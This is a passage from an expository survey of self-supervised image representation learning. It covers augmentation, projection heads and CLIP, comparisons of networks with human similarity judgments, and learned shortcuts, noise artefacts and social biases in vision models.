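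Leaving out augmentation also affects what a network learns. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analysed a simple network trained on artificial images, which combined a few patterns shared by many images with strong noise that was different in each. Without augmentation, the network learned mainly the noise, because noise is very useful for telling images apart. Wen and Li then made two copies of each image, hiding half of the values in one copy and the other half in the other. The noise in one half doesn't help predict the noise in the other, but the shared patterns appear in both, so the network learned the patterns. Their proof covers only this simplified setting, though their experiments with real photographs showed the same tendency.

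Chen and colleagues compared augmentations for SimCLR by using ImageNet's labels to train a classifier on the learned representations. Stronger colour distortion raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, so they kept it. When they trained the same kind of network on labels from the start, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, which suggests that colour was somewhat useful for identifying the objects. Labels therefore helped to shape SimCLR's objective, even though SimCLR does not train on them. A task that depends more on colour, such as telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, might have led to a different choice.

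Balestriero and LeCun found that LeJEPA's training loss predicts classification accuracy well, with a rank correlation of about 85%, so a researcher could choose between training runs without labels. But they needed labels to establish the correlation, and a person still has to choose the views. They write that designers base the prediction task on prior knowledge of the data, so that the views share the information the designers hope to capture.

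Masked methods need fewer of these choices, because hiding patches does not train the model to ignore colour or orientation. But people also select the training photographs. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3 learned from a curated set of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Someone thought each of these scenes was worth photographing and sharing, and usually pointed the camera at what interested them.

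### The projection head

In SimCLR, the representation that researchers later use is a list of 2,048 numbers. During training, a small extra network called the *projection head* converts this list to 128 numbers, and SimCLR computes its loss on those rather than directly on the representation. BYOL, VICReg and DINO also have projection heads. Researchers usually discard the head after training.

Researchers discard the projection head after pretraining because the representation works better without it. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier was more than 10 percentage points more accurate when trained on the head's input than on its output. The head is still needed during pretraining, since leaving it out also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Their explanation is that the loss trains the head's output to stay the same across augmentations, and the head can remove the information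 that the augmentations change while the layers below keep it.

They tested this by adding rotation to the augmentations and trying to recover each photograph's rotation. They succeeded 67.6% of the time using the numbers before the head, but only 25.6% of the time using those after it, barely better than guessing among four options. For telling an original picture from one with added noise, accuracy was 99.5% before the head and 59.6% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

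The projection head complicates the idea of a perfect solution, because proofs about InfoNCE apply to the head's output, while people use the representation below the head, which the loss shapes only indirectly. A developer who declares colour irrelevant may still get a network from which a probe can read colour. Researchers discard the head's output even though it reflects the objective most closely, and they base this choice mainly on how well the network identifies categories. A different choice could be better for other purposes. Aubret and colleagues found that layers inside the head often match people's similarity judgments better than the representation below it does.

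### Captions, and whether CLIP is self-supervised

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches photographs with text. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. Training rewards CLIP for picking each photograph's caption out of all the captions in a batch, and each caption's photograph out of all the photographs. The loss is InfoNCE again, with captions in place of second crops, and the mismatched pairs prevent collapse.

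A network that solves CLIP's training task perfectly must keep whatever in a photograph helps to identify its caption, and may discard whatever people do not write about. If people caption two very different photographs "a dog on a beach", training encourages the network to give them similar representations. The network can discard the clouds if nobody mentions them. In SimCLR, a researcher chooses which differences to ignore, whereas in CLIP this depends on what millions of people wrote in captions for their own reasons.

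CLIP also has a final projection, but users normally keep it because it puts images in a space where they can be compared with text. In the larger version that Kitessa and Zhao (2026) examined in *Beyond Compression*, the projection shortens the list of numbers representing an image from 1,024 to 768. They measured how well the list reflects the mix of coarse and fine detail in a picture, and found that the projection loses about as much of this information as a random projection to the same length would. It does not seem to strip out this information the way SimCLR's head strips out rotation.

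There is a good case for calling CLIP self-supervised. Nobody labeled images specifically to train it, and the right answer comes with the data, as it does when a language model predicts the next word of an existing sentence. The image-text pairs also cost far less than new human judgments would. Anyone who calls next-token prediction self-supervised, even though people wrote all the text, has some reason to say the same of CLIP.

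One argument against counting caption-trained models such as CLIP as self-supervised is that a caption is a human judgment about what a photograph shows. Captions lead a model to represent two dogs similarly because people used the same word for both, and labels work the same way. Balestriero and LeCun list image-caption pairs among the "supervised forms" of view because people produced part of the data. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, also separate CLIP from networks that learn from images alone, and found that it matches people's representations of objects in finer detail than those networks do.

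CLIP counts as self-supervised if the aim is to avoid paying for new judgments, but not if the aim is to find out whether a network can arrive at people's groupings without getting them from people, because its captions already contain many of those groupings. The second sense matters more for whether an objective can replace human judgment, since CLIP reuses judgments that people had already made. When CLIP agrees with people better than SimCLR does, the captions are a likely reason, so its success is weak evidence that photographs alone would have been enough.

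## Which image objectives agree with human similarity judgments

Many different representations would satisfy an objective such as SimCLR's, so researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether a trained network will group objects as people do, and have to test it. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave more than 70 pretrained networks the odd-one-out test on photographs from THINGS, a comparison that later studies build on. The networks differed in design, size, training data and objective, so the researchers could look for which of these factors were associated with agreement with human judgments.

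### What mattered in the 2022 comparison

A network's design and size had very little effect on how often it agreed with people. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L were both trained on ImageNet's labels with the same objective. Inception-V1 classifies 73.6% of images correctly and NASNet-L 80.8%, but they agreed with people about equally often, on 50.4% and 51.7% of triplets. Across all the networks, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people was only 0.10.

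The objective mattered more, even among networks that learned from the same labels. A ResNet-50 trained with slightly softened labels agreed with people on 45.8% of triplets, while one whose loss compared representations only by their direction agreed on 52.8%.

The table gives results for a range of training tasks. The networks in the first seven rows are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs, and the first six used no labels. Random guessing would score 33.3% on the odd-one-out test, and the noise ceiling is 67.2%.

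| Training task | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving jigsaw puzzles | Jigsaw | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Guessing how far a photograph was rotated | RotNet | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Putting two crops in the same cluster | SwAV | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Matching crops without negatives | Barlow Twins | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
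| Matching crops with negatives | SimCLR | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Matching crops with negatives | MoCo-v2 | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Naming 1,000 ImageNet categories | ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Matching photographs with captions | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| Naming about 30,000 categories | ViT-G/14 | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Networks pretrained on the jigsaw and rotation tasks agree least with human similarity judgments, which is unsurprising because they also do poorly on ImageNet. Among the newer methods, SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg classify ImageNet images more accurately than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 but agree less with people.

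Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that using negatives, the images a contrastive loss pushes apart, improves agreement with people. One might have expected the opposite, because a contrastive loss separates even photographs of two different dogs, while Barlow Twins and VICReg don't push images apart. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers two contrastive networks and three others. The two contrastive networks also came from one software library and the other three from the methods' own developers, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as how long the networks trained.

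Training on human labels brought the network's own distances only slightly closer to human similarity judgments. ResNet-50 scored 50.9% when trained on ImageNet's labels, a few points above SimCLR, which used the same photographs without labels. The difference disappeared after a linear probe, when the label-trained network scored 56.0% and SimCLR scored 56.4%.

CLIP shows the reverse pattern. The distances in this large version of CLIP agreed with people slightly less often than SimCLR's, but a probe raised its score by 14 points, well above SimCLR's best. CLIP had apparently learned more of the distinctions people use but weighted them differently. Before probing, networks trained on captions were among the best at triplets that depended on animals and among the worst at those that depended on vehicles.

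Captions were not necessary for this result, since ViT-G/14 did just as well after learning from about three billion images with category labels. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of human descriptions from that of the amount of data, because every self-supervised network in it had learned from ImageNet alone, while the caption-trained networks had learned from at least 400 million images.

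Training on more data of the same kind may not improve scores much further. The caption-trained networks learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet their scores after probing were within two points of one another. All of them scored below the 64% reached by a statistical model fitted directly to people's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that closing the gap will take a different kind of supervision.

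### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A network's average score over random triplets doesn't show which human judgments it matches. The network might separate animals from vehicles but fail to match how people compare one animal with another. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish coarse agreement from fine-grained agreement and applied it to 27 networks.

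The first analysis was ordinary representational similarity analysis, which compares a network's distances with people's over all pairs of objects. The correlation with people was about 0.4 both for networks trained on labels and for those trained contrastively without labels, and about 0.5 for CLIP networks. These objectives looked much alike, but the masked autoencoder, which fills in missing pixels, had a correlation of only about 0.1.

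The second test removes the names of the objects. A program receives people's distances between 1,854 objects and a network's distances between the same objects, and has to work out which object is which from the distances alone. Suppose that people place cat and dog 1 unit apart, dog and candelabra 4 apart, and cat and candelabra 5 apart. The network has three unnamed objects, with A and B 2 apart, B and C 5 apart, and A and C 6 apart. For each way of pairing them up, we can add the squared differences between the two sets of distances:

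- cat = A, dog = B, candelabra = C: (1 − 2)² + (4 − 5)² + (5 − 6)² = 3
- cat = B, dog = A, candelabra = C: (1 − 2)² + (4 − 6)² + (5 − 5)² = 5
- cat = C, dog = B, candelabra = A: (1 − 5)² + (4 − 2)² + (5 − 6)² = 21

The first pairing has the lowest total, and it is correct. Swapping the cat and the dog raises the total only slightly, so a small error in the network's distances would be enough to confuse them. Confusing the cat with the candelabra would take a much larger error. With 1,854 objects, there are far too many pairings to try them all, so the program searches for a good one using Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Takahashi and colleagues ran this search 500 times for each network.

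On this test, three of the eight CLIP networks matched around 20% of the objects or more, and the best matched 26%. Random pairing would match about one object in the whole set. A few networks trained on labels reached about 10%, but no self-supervised network did better than chance. Two of the three SimCLR networks reached about 10% in publicly available versions that had extra training on ImageNet's labels.

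CLIP's success was uneven. Most of the other networks trained on labels or captions also stayed near chance when Takahashi and colleagues used the pairing with the lowest total. These networks reached about 10% only when the researchers used the right answers to pick the best of the 500 attempts. The best self-supervised network got 1.5% when its best attempt was picked the same way.

When a match also counted as correct if it landed in the right broad category, such as animals or tools, the best CLIP networks scored about 50%, against roughly 15% for chance. The contrastive networks trained without labels reached about 25%, and only with help from the right answers. But when a clustering program grouped each network's representations, the contrastive networks' groups resembled human categories almost as closely as those of networks trained on labels. The contrastive networks seem to put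 animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but not to arrange the groups relative to one another as people do.

A second set of experiments appears to contradict the finding that self-supervised networks match people worst on fine detail. In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out choices for three kinds of triplet: images from broadly different categories, images from a single category, and images that tested where one category ends and another begins. They report that networks trained on images and text matched people best on broad categories, while self-supervised networks matched them best on fine distinctions.

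Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "fine". A network needs only the distances among three dogs to choose the odd one out, but to pass the test without names, it needs every dog in the right place relative to the other 1,853 objects. Similarly, if an atlas had an accurate street plan of every town but put the towns themselves in the wrong places, a reader could still tell which of three streets in one town is farthest from the others, but could not identify the towns from the distances between them.

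The networks also differed. Takahashi and colleagues tested SimCLR, SEER (a large network trained with SwAV's method) and a masked autoencoder. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives results from 473 participants. Its scores for the new triplets include two versions of DINO, which trains a student network to match a teacher.

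On distinctions within a category, the original DINO matched human judgments 62.9% of the time, close to the ceiling of 65.9%. No other network scored above 57.7%. DINO was trained without labels or captions, so this is a strong result for self-supervision.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that captions work best for broad categories. Among the pretrained networks, DINOv2, which also learns from images alone, scored highest on broad triplets, at 57.4%. A standard classifier trained on labels scored lowest, at 36.1%, barely better than guessing. Classifiers and networks that match images with captions had a clear advantage only at the boundaries between categories, where they scored from 82% to 94%. CapPa, a network trained to write captions, scored 70% there, so training on captions does not guarantee a high score. A classifier should score well at these boundaries because its loss directly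 rewards telling categories apart.

Many networks do poorly on broad categories that people find obvious. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because the usual objectives concentrate on distinguishing close matches. SimCLR's loss, for instance, pushes hardest on the non-matches most similar to a photograph, so when the photograph shows a dog, the loss has little effect on where a teapot ends up. A classifier's loss is low once each category has its own region, regardless of which regions are neighbours. In one standard classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

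### Training on eight categories

If the usual objectives neglect broad differences, one could train a network only on those differences. Mehta and Bonner (2026) did this with as few as two categories in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*.

To make the categories, they ran ImageNet's photographs through a pretrained network such as CLIP and found the direction in which its representations varied most. They split the photographs in half along this direction. For CLIP, one half contained mostly natural things and the other mostly manufactured ones. They then split the photographs again along the directions with the second and third most variation, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 categories. They trained a new network from scratch to predict which of the eight categories each photograph belonged to.

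The new network was a simple one based on AlexNet, a 2012 design. Its distances still matched human similarity judgments for THINGS better than those of any pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. It also did better than an otherwise identical network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, both overall and on 82% of the individual objects. Even with only 10,000 photographs, networks trained on broad categories beat the 1,000-category network trained on about a million. Training on broad categories also worked better than training on 1,000 categories in three more modern designs.

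Mehta and Bonner statistically tested their network's lead over the 1,000-category network, but not its lead over CLIP and DINOv3. CLIP and DINOv3 also differ from their network in data and training, so that comparison is only rough.

The measure favours broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis over all pairs of objects, and most pairs of everyday objects, such as a gorilla and an engine, come from different broad categories. A network can score well on these pairs even if its similarities between dogs are quite different from people's judgments. Mehta and Bonner accept that a network can't learn to recognise particular kinds of object from eight categories alone.

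The new network may have inherited people's broad categories from CLIP, which grouped the photographs and was itself trained on hundreds of millions of captions written by people. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information about any one photograph, but Mehta and Bonner point out that this limit does not apply to the knowledge used to draw the categories.

In one of several controls, they skipped the pretrained network and split the photographs by their raw pixels, which mainly separates images by properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these categories matched recordings from human and monkey brains less well than an untrained network did. Training on a few broad categories is therefore not enough, and the categories also have to be reasonable.

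Another control used eight categories made by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model classified each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories on these distinctions, and the researchers corrected its answers. A network trained on the eight categories also agreed with people better than the 1,000-category network did, though slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP's categories. The result therefore doesn't depend on CLIP, but this control relies on human judgment more explicitly, because people chose the distinctions and checked the answers.

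The most important control for self-supervision took its categories from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. Networks trained on eight or more of these categories matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-category network, which was trained on over a million human labels. Networks trained on only two or four did no better than the 1,000-category network. People influenced the DINOv3-based results only by taking and selecting the photographs. This suggests that a self-supervised network can learn the broad divisions people use, and that a coarser objective can make them more prominent.

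### Dimensions that many networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for what 162 networks with different designs, objectives and data have in common. They then checked whether humans share it.

The researchers first calculated how similarly each network represents every pair of photographs in a set of 22,248 showing the THINGS objects. They then summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions per network. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. For example, one dimension might have high numbers for food and low numbers for everything else. For every two networks, the researchers paired each dimension of one with a dimension of the other and measured how closely the two matched. A dimension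 that recurs across networks has high *universality*.

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared a kind of object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. People saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared kind of object or idea, sometimes along with a shared appearance.

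The more universal dimensions also predicted human choices better. Using only the more universal half of their dimensions, the networks picked the same odd one out as people 42% of the time, compared with 37% using the other half. Networks with more universal dimensions overall also agreed with people more (correlation of 0.76).

But no single feature of training explained why some networks had more universal dimensions than others. Architecture, size, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data made no significant difference. Networks trained on captions scored slightly lower than similar ones trained only on images, though this difference could have been due to chance.

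This need not contradict the 2022 finding that the objective matters, because the two studies measured different things. Universality depends on whether other networks have the same dimensions, while agreement with people also depends on how much weight the network gives each dimension. Suppose two networks both have one dimension for animals and another for brown things. The first gives more weight to the animal dimension, so it pairs a brown dog with a white cat. The second gives more weight to brownness, so it pairs the dog with a brown teapot. Their dimensions are equally universal, but most people would choose the same pair as the first network. Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions contribute no more to a network's similarities than the others do, so networks could easily differ in this way.

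Their results do not rule out an effect of the objective on universality either. One comparison used 23 networks that had the same design and training images but learned different visual tasks. The type of task made a large difference, and networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions. In another comparison, of ten self-supervised networks, the contrastive ones scored higher than the rest, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. That comparison counted Barlow Twins and SwAV as contrastive, whereas the 2022 study put them in the opposite group, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier claim about negatives.

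### Repairing the distances with human choices

The most thorough attempt to correct a network's distances is AligNet, a fine-tuning method from Muttenthaler and colleagues that later appeared in *Nature*. It uses a limited set of human choices to produce as many imitation choices as the researchers want. It has four steps:

1. The researchers start with SigLIP, a network that learned from images and text, and use it to build a *teacher*. They leave the network itself unchanged and fit a linear map to its representations, so that the new distances reproduce people's choices on THINGS. A penalty keeps the map from disturbing which items are close neighbours.
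2. The teacher computes a representation of every ImageNet training photograph, and a clustering program sorts these representations into broad groups.
3. A program draws triplets with two photographs from one group and one from another. The teacher's similarities give a probability that each pair is the closest.
4. The researchers fine-tune a different pretrained network, the *student*, to give the same probabilities. Another penalty keeps the student's internal settings close to their original values, so that it doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining.

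The student learns from probabilities because a single answer would hide how doubtful a triplet is. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The student already has the right odd one out, but its loss is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.20

and the loss reaches zero only when all three probabilities match. The teacher's own targets work in a similar way. They come from a statistical model that estimates how people would divide on each triplet. As a result, students became unsure about the same triplets as people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was at most 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 afterwards.

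AligNet helped most with those broad triplets. The students scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, compared with 57.4% for the best network before AligNet. They also exceeded the 61.9% rate at which people agreed with one another. This is possible because the researchers scored networks against the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. On fine distinctions, the best student scored 62.9%, no higher than the original DINO, which was trained without human choices.

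Mahner and colleagues tested nine AligNet networks independently, using their 50-dimension summaries. Average accuracy on the THINGS triplets rose from 0.480 to 0.579, or from about 43% to 73% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. Eight of the nine networks also gained more universal dimensions, so they became more similar to other networks as well as to people.

The rise from 0.480 to 0.579 probably slightly overstates AligNet's benefit, because the teacher had learned from judgments of the same THINGS objects. The gains on the broad triplets are better evidence, since those judgments came from a new experiment. Students also improved on older collections in which people had rated pairs of images or arranged them on a screen.

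In AligNet, the teacher's map, like a linear probe, only changes how much weight SigLIP's existing distinctions get. The need for AligNet therefore does not necessarily mean that pretraining missed people's broad categories and people had to supply them.

The source of the students' improvement is harder to identify, because fine-tuning can alter a whole network. A student that had never seen a caption could pick up distinctions that SigLIP had learned from captions, and some of its improvement might come from those distinctions rather than from the odd-one-out choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with a version that lacked the human alignment, and had people judge cases where the two disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with AligNet, so the human choices also contributed to the improvement.

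Mehta and Bonner's experiments suggest that part of what human choices contribute could come from automatically generated categories. Eight or more categories drawn from DINOv3 also moved a network closer to human judgments, without any odd-one-out choices. Ordinary pretraining therefore mainly lacks emphasis on broad differences, and human choices are one way to add it. They remain the more direct way, because the pixel-based categories were just as broad but failed, so a developer who generates categories automatically still needs people to check whether they would divide images the same way.

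Adding language to a model doesn't remove the problem either. Google's general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks on the three kinds of triplet, but did clearly worse than the AligNet students.

Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions, so a network that matched them perfectly might not be the most useful one. Aligning networks with human judgments still helped in their tests. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when classifiers had only one labelled example of each category. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people usually get right.

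## Unwanted structure learned by image objectives

A low odd-one-out score shows that a network groups objects differently from people, but not what the network has learned. Some of this may be *unwanted structure*, meaning regularities that lower the loss but that people would reject if they examined them with relevant information. For example, a network can achieve a low loss by using watermarks to tell which way up photographs are, but few people would want it to recognise objects that way. The definition also covers distinctions that a network fails to make, such as between ripe and unripe tomatoes.

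Structure can be unplanned without being unwanted. SimCLR's designers did not specify that their network should group animals together, but they would hardly object that it does. Whether structure is unwanted also depends on what the network is for. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) point out that almost any cue could be useful to someone, as watermarks are for a program that detects them. The usual purposes here are recognising objects and judging how alike they are.

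### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is an easy cue that lets a network do its training task without learning what researchers hoped the task would teach. For example, colour fringes helped Doersch and colleagues' network locate patches, and watermarks and logos help a network work out a photograph's rotation.

Minderer and colleagues measured how much shortcuts harm learned representations by adding them to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They trained a network to detect rotation and then fitted a classifier to its representations. The classifier named the right category for 81.8% of the original pictures. When they added a small arrow to the corner of each picture before training, accuracy fell to 17.8%, not far above guessing, because the network could use the arrow to detect rotation without learning much about objects. Artificial colour fringes lowered accuracy to 19.3%.

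Their remedy is a second network, called a *lens*, that edits each picture before the first network receives it. Training rewards the lens for making the rotation task harder and penalises it for changing many pixels, so it learns to erase small cues that the first network relies on. The lens raised accuracy to 76.8% with the arrows and 73.5% with the fringes, which didn't quite restore what had been lost. It adds about a sixth to the number of settings to train. It can also erase things people would want to keep, such as a dog's eyes, so the researchers trained the first network on the unedited pictures as well.

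Contrastive training can also produce shortcuts. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that a network can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while ignoring a feature entirely. For example, if every photograph had its own colour and its own shape, a network could use colour alone to match all the copies and spread the photographs evenly over the sphere, and its loss would be as low as if it also used shape. The proof assumes very many negatives, and features that vary independently and evenly, which the features of real photographs rarely do.

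The problem also arose in their experiments. They trained 33 networks on artificial images that each had one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks with a lower loss tended to be better at identifying colour but worse at identifying shape and texture. In another experiment, they pasted handwritten digits over photographs. Networks with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better but the objects underneath worse.

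An obvious response is to make the training task harder, for example by choosing negatives that resemble the anchor. This helped the networks learn shape and texture but made them worse at colour. If the anchor and all its negatives are red, colour doesn't help the network find the match, so the network has to use other features and gains nothing by encoding colour. Robinson and colleagues proved that if the match and all the negatives share a feature with the anchor, every network with the lowest possible loss ignores that feature.

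Robinson and colleagues propose another way to make the task harder, implicit feature modification, which changes the representations instead of the images. In the earlier worked example, an anchor had a similarity of 0.8 to its match and 0.5 and 0.2 to two negatives, which gave a loss of 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1. If the method lowers the first similarity by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.33. To reduce it again, the network has to find more differences between the photographs. Training averages this loss with the ordinary one, so the network still benefits from the features it already uses. They report that the network lost fewer features and did better on photographs and medical images. The method takes no extra computation, but someone has to choose the size of the change.

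### Patterns in white noise

More recent networks have a different problem. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave networks images of white noise, in which every pixel is random. Neighbouring patches are unrelated, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 represented them in regular patterns, such as smooth waves across the picture. The pattern was faint in the original DINO. The title compares the effect to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in random shapes.

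The same pattern affects how the models represent real photographs. In a mid-sized DINOv3, the 2% of directions that carried the pattern accounted for 65% of the variation between patches. Two patches could therefore have similar representations because of the pattern, even if they belonged to different objects. Both newer models were far worse than DINO at picking out objects by comparing patches.

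Lin and colleagues traced the problem to the part of the objective that trains a network to predict the representations of hidden patches. They trained networks that differed only in their loss, and the pattern stayed strong up to the last layer when the loss included this part but faded when it didn't. They suggest that predicting hidden patches teaches a network strong expectations, which then appear even when nothing in the image supports them. The experiment is good evidence that the loss is responsible, but it doesn't establish that their explanation is correct.

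Researchers can use one noise image to find the directions that carry the pattern, then shrink those directions without any training or labels. On one collection of everyday photographs, this repair raised the mid-sized DINOv3's success at locating an object from 27.0% to 58.7%, so the network had already learned much of what the task requires. The pattern matters less when researchers train a classifier on the patches, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 already do very well on such tests.

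### What augmentation removes

Augmentation guards against some shortcuts, but it can also remove information that people need. Xiao and colleagues kept more of this information by giving each kind of alteration its own projection head. For the colour head, the match is a copy of the photograph with the same colour shift as the anchor but a different crop and rotation. Copies with other colour shifts count as negatives, so this head has to encode colour.

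Adding heads for colour and rotation raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 36.7% to 39.6%, and on 102 kinds of flower, with five labelled examples of each, from 67.9% to 70.9%. But it lowered accuracy on 100 ordinary ImageNet categories from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the outputs of all the heads brought ImageNet accuracy back to 81.2%, but reduced accuracy on the flowers to 68.1%. In another test, a rotation head alone improved recognition of objects in unusual positions from 29.2% to 34.2%, but reduced accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs from 48.2% to 42.7%.

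These results are from 2020, but the conflict remains. According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), DINOv2 and DINOv3 still train on copies of images with cropping, blur and altered colours.

Using less augmentation causes other problems. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 networks record how someone took or processed a photograph. People cannot see many of the differences this makes to the image. Networks trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive. A linear classifier could use their representations to distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy. Self-supervised networks generally revealed the least about processing.

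These traces also affect which photographs a network treats as similar. For one version of CLIP, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. This structure is clearly unwanted, because hardly anyone sorting photographs by subject would want the camera to matter. Ramos and colleagues suspect that caption-trained networks keep these traces because their training lacks strong augmentation. If so, augmentations that make a network worse at telling birds apart may also stop it from grouping photographs by camera.

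### What cropping teaches

Cropping has a more specific effect. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) measured how consistently a network responds to an object when its appearance changes. They used the ten numbers in each network's representation that stayed most consistent, with 100% as the highest possible score. They compared MoCo-v2, a contrastive network, with one trained on ImageNet's labels:

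| Change | MoCo-v2 | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Something hides part of the object | 84.2% | 80.9% |
| The object turns | 85.2% | 89.5% |
| A different object of the same category | 62.5% | 66.1% |

MoCo-v2 did better only when something hid part of the object. A crop removes part of a chair, much as a table in front of it would, but no crop of a photograph taken from the front shows the back. The contrastive loss also pushes the representations of different chairs apart, while training on labels draws them together.

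Newer networks may handle changes of viewpoint better. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* tested networks on comparing objects seen from different angles. With realistic scenes, most networks had the information needed for the task in their early and middle layers but lost it in their later layers, while DINOv3 kept it. DINOv3 is much larger than MoCo-v2 and was trained on far more images with a different loss, so it's unclear which of these explains the result.

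Video offers a more direct fix, because movement of objects and cameras provides different views of the same object. Purushwalkam and Gupta tracked regions from frame to frame and used the different views as matches. Their network was more robust to changes of viewpoint and better at recognising objects than MoCo-v2 trained on the same data. The method needs suitable video and a way to track a region through it.

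### Objects that occur together

If one crop of a living room shows a chair and another shows a table, a contrastive loss trains the network to represent them similarly. Purushwalkam and Gupta considered this plainly wrong for recognising objects. They argued that contrastive training still works because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing.

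To estimate how often this fails, Aubret and colleagues used a trained classifier to label what each crop showed in a million pairs of crops from ImageNet. With standard settings, about 15% of the pairs appeared to show different kinds of object, such as a mug and some food. The figure is approximate because the classifier sometimes mislabels small crops.

They then tested whether networks learn which objects occur together. They removed the backgrounds from pictures of objects, so that a picture of a fork contained no food, and compared how similar the networks' representations of the objects were with how often the objects appeared together in everyday scenes. In BYOL, the rank correlation was 0.035 for the representation that researchers normally use, but 0.223 inside the projection head. This may explain why the head also matched human similarity judgments more closely (0.227 compared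 with 0.183). Across 101 layers from various networks, those that better reflected which objects occur together also tended to agree better with human judgments.

It is hard to say whether this structure is unwanted. Nobody planned it, and the usual justification for cropping assumes that both crops show the same object. But people also tend to find objects similar when they occur together. The association between forks and food could therefore be welcome in a network meant to judge similarity as people do, but unwanted in one meant to tell forks from food. The head is clearly worse for telling objects apart. In BYOL, accuracy at matching objects of the same kind fell from 89.9% before the head to 71.7% at its last layer.

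Aubret and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 300 random groups, so a group could contain both boats and elephants. They then trained networks on pairs of photographs, with some pairs showing two different categories from the same group. When 30% of the pairs were mixed, accuracy at recognising categories rose by up to 5.52 percentage points, but it fell with more mixed pairs. Most people would deny that boats resemble elephants, but they would probably welcome the better recognition. Since a pairing that people would reject can still help training, they need to judge the resulting representation. Nobody outside Meta can check what DINOv2's head learned, because the company has not released it.

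### Social associations

A network that learns from photographs that forks go with food can also learn that women go with kitchens. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) looked for such associations in SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel of an image. Both were trained on ImageNet without labels.

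They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. For each photograph of a man or woman, they calculated its average cosine similarity to pictures about careers and subtracted its average similarity to pictures about family. They then divided the difference between the men's average and the women's by the standard deviation across all the photographs. The result is an effect size, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

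Both networks associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.74 for SimCLRv2 and 0.62 for iGPT. They also associated Black people with weapons and White people with tools (1.38 and 0.86), though this test used only six photographs of each group. At least one network showed a significant human-like association in 8 of 15 tests, including a harmless preference for flowers over insects.

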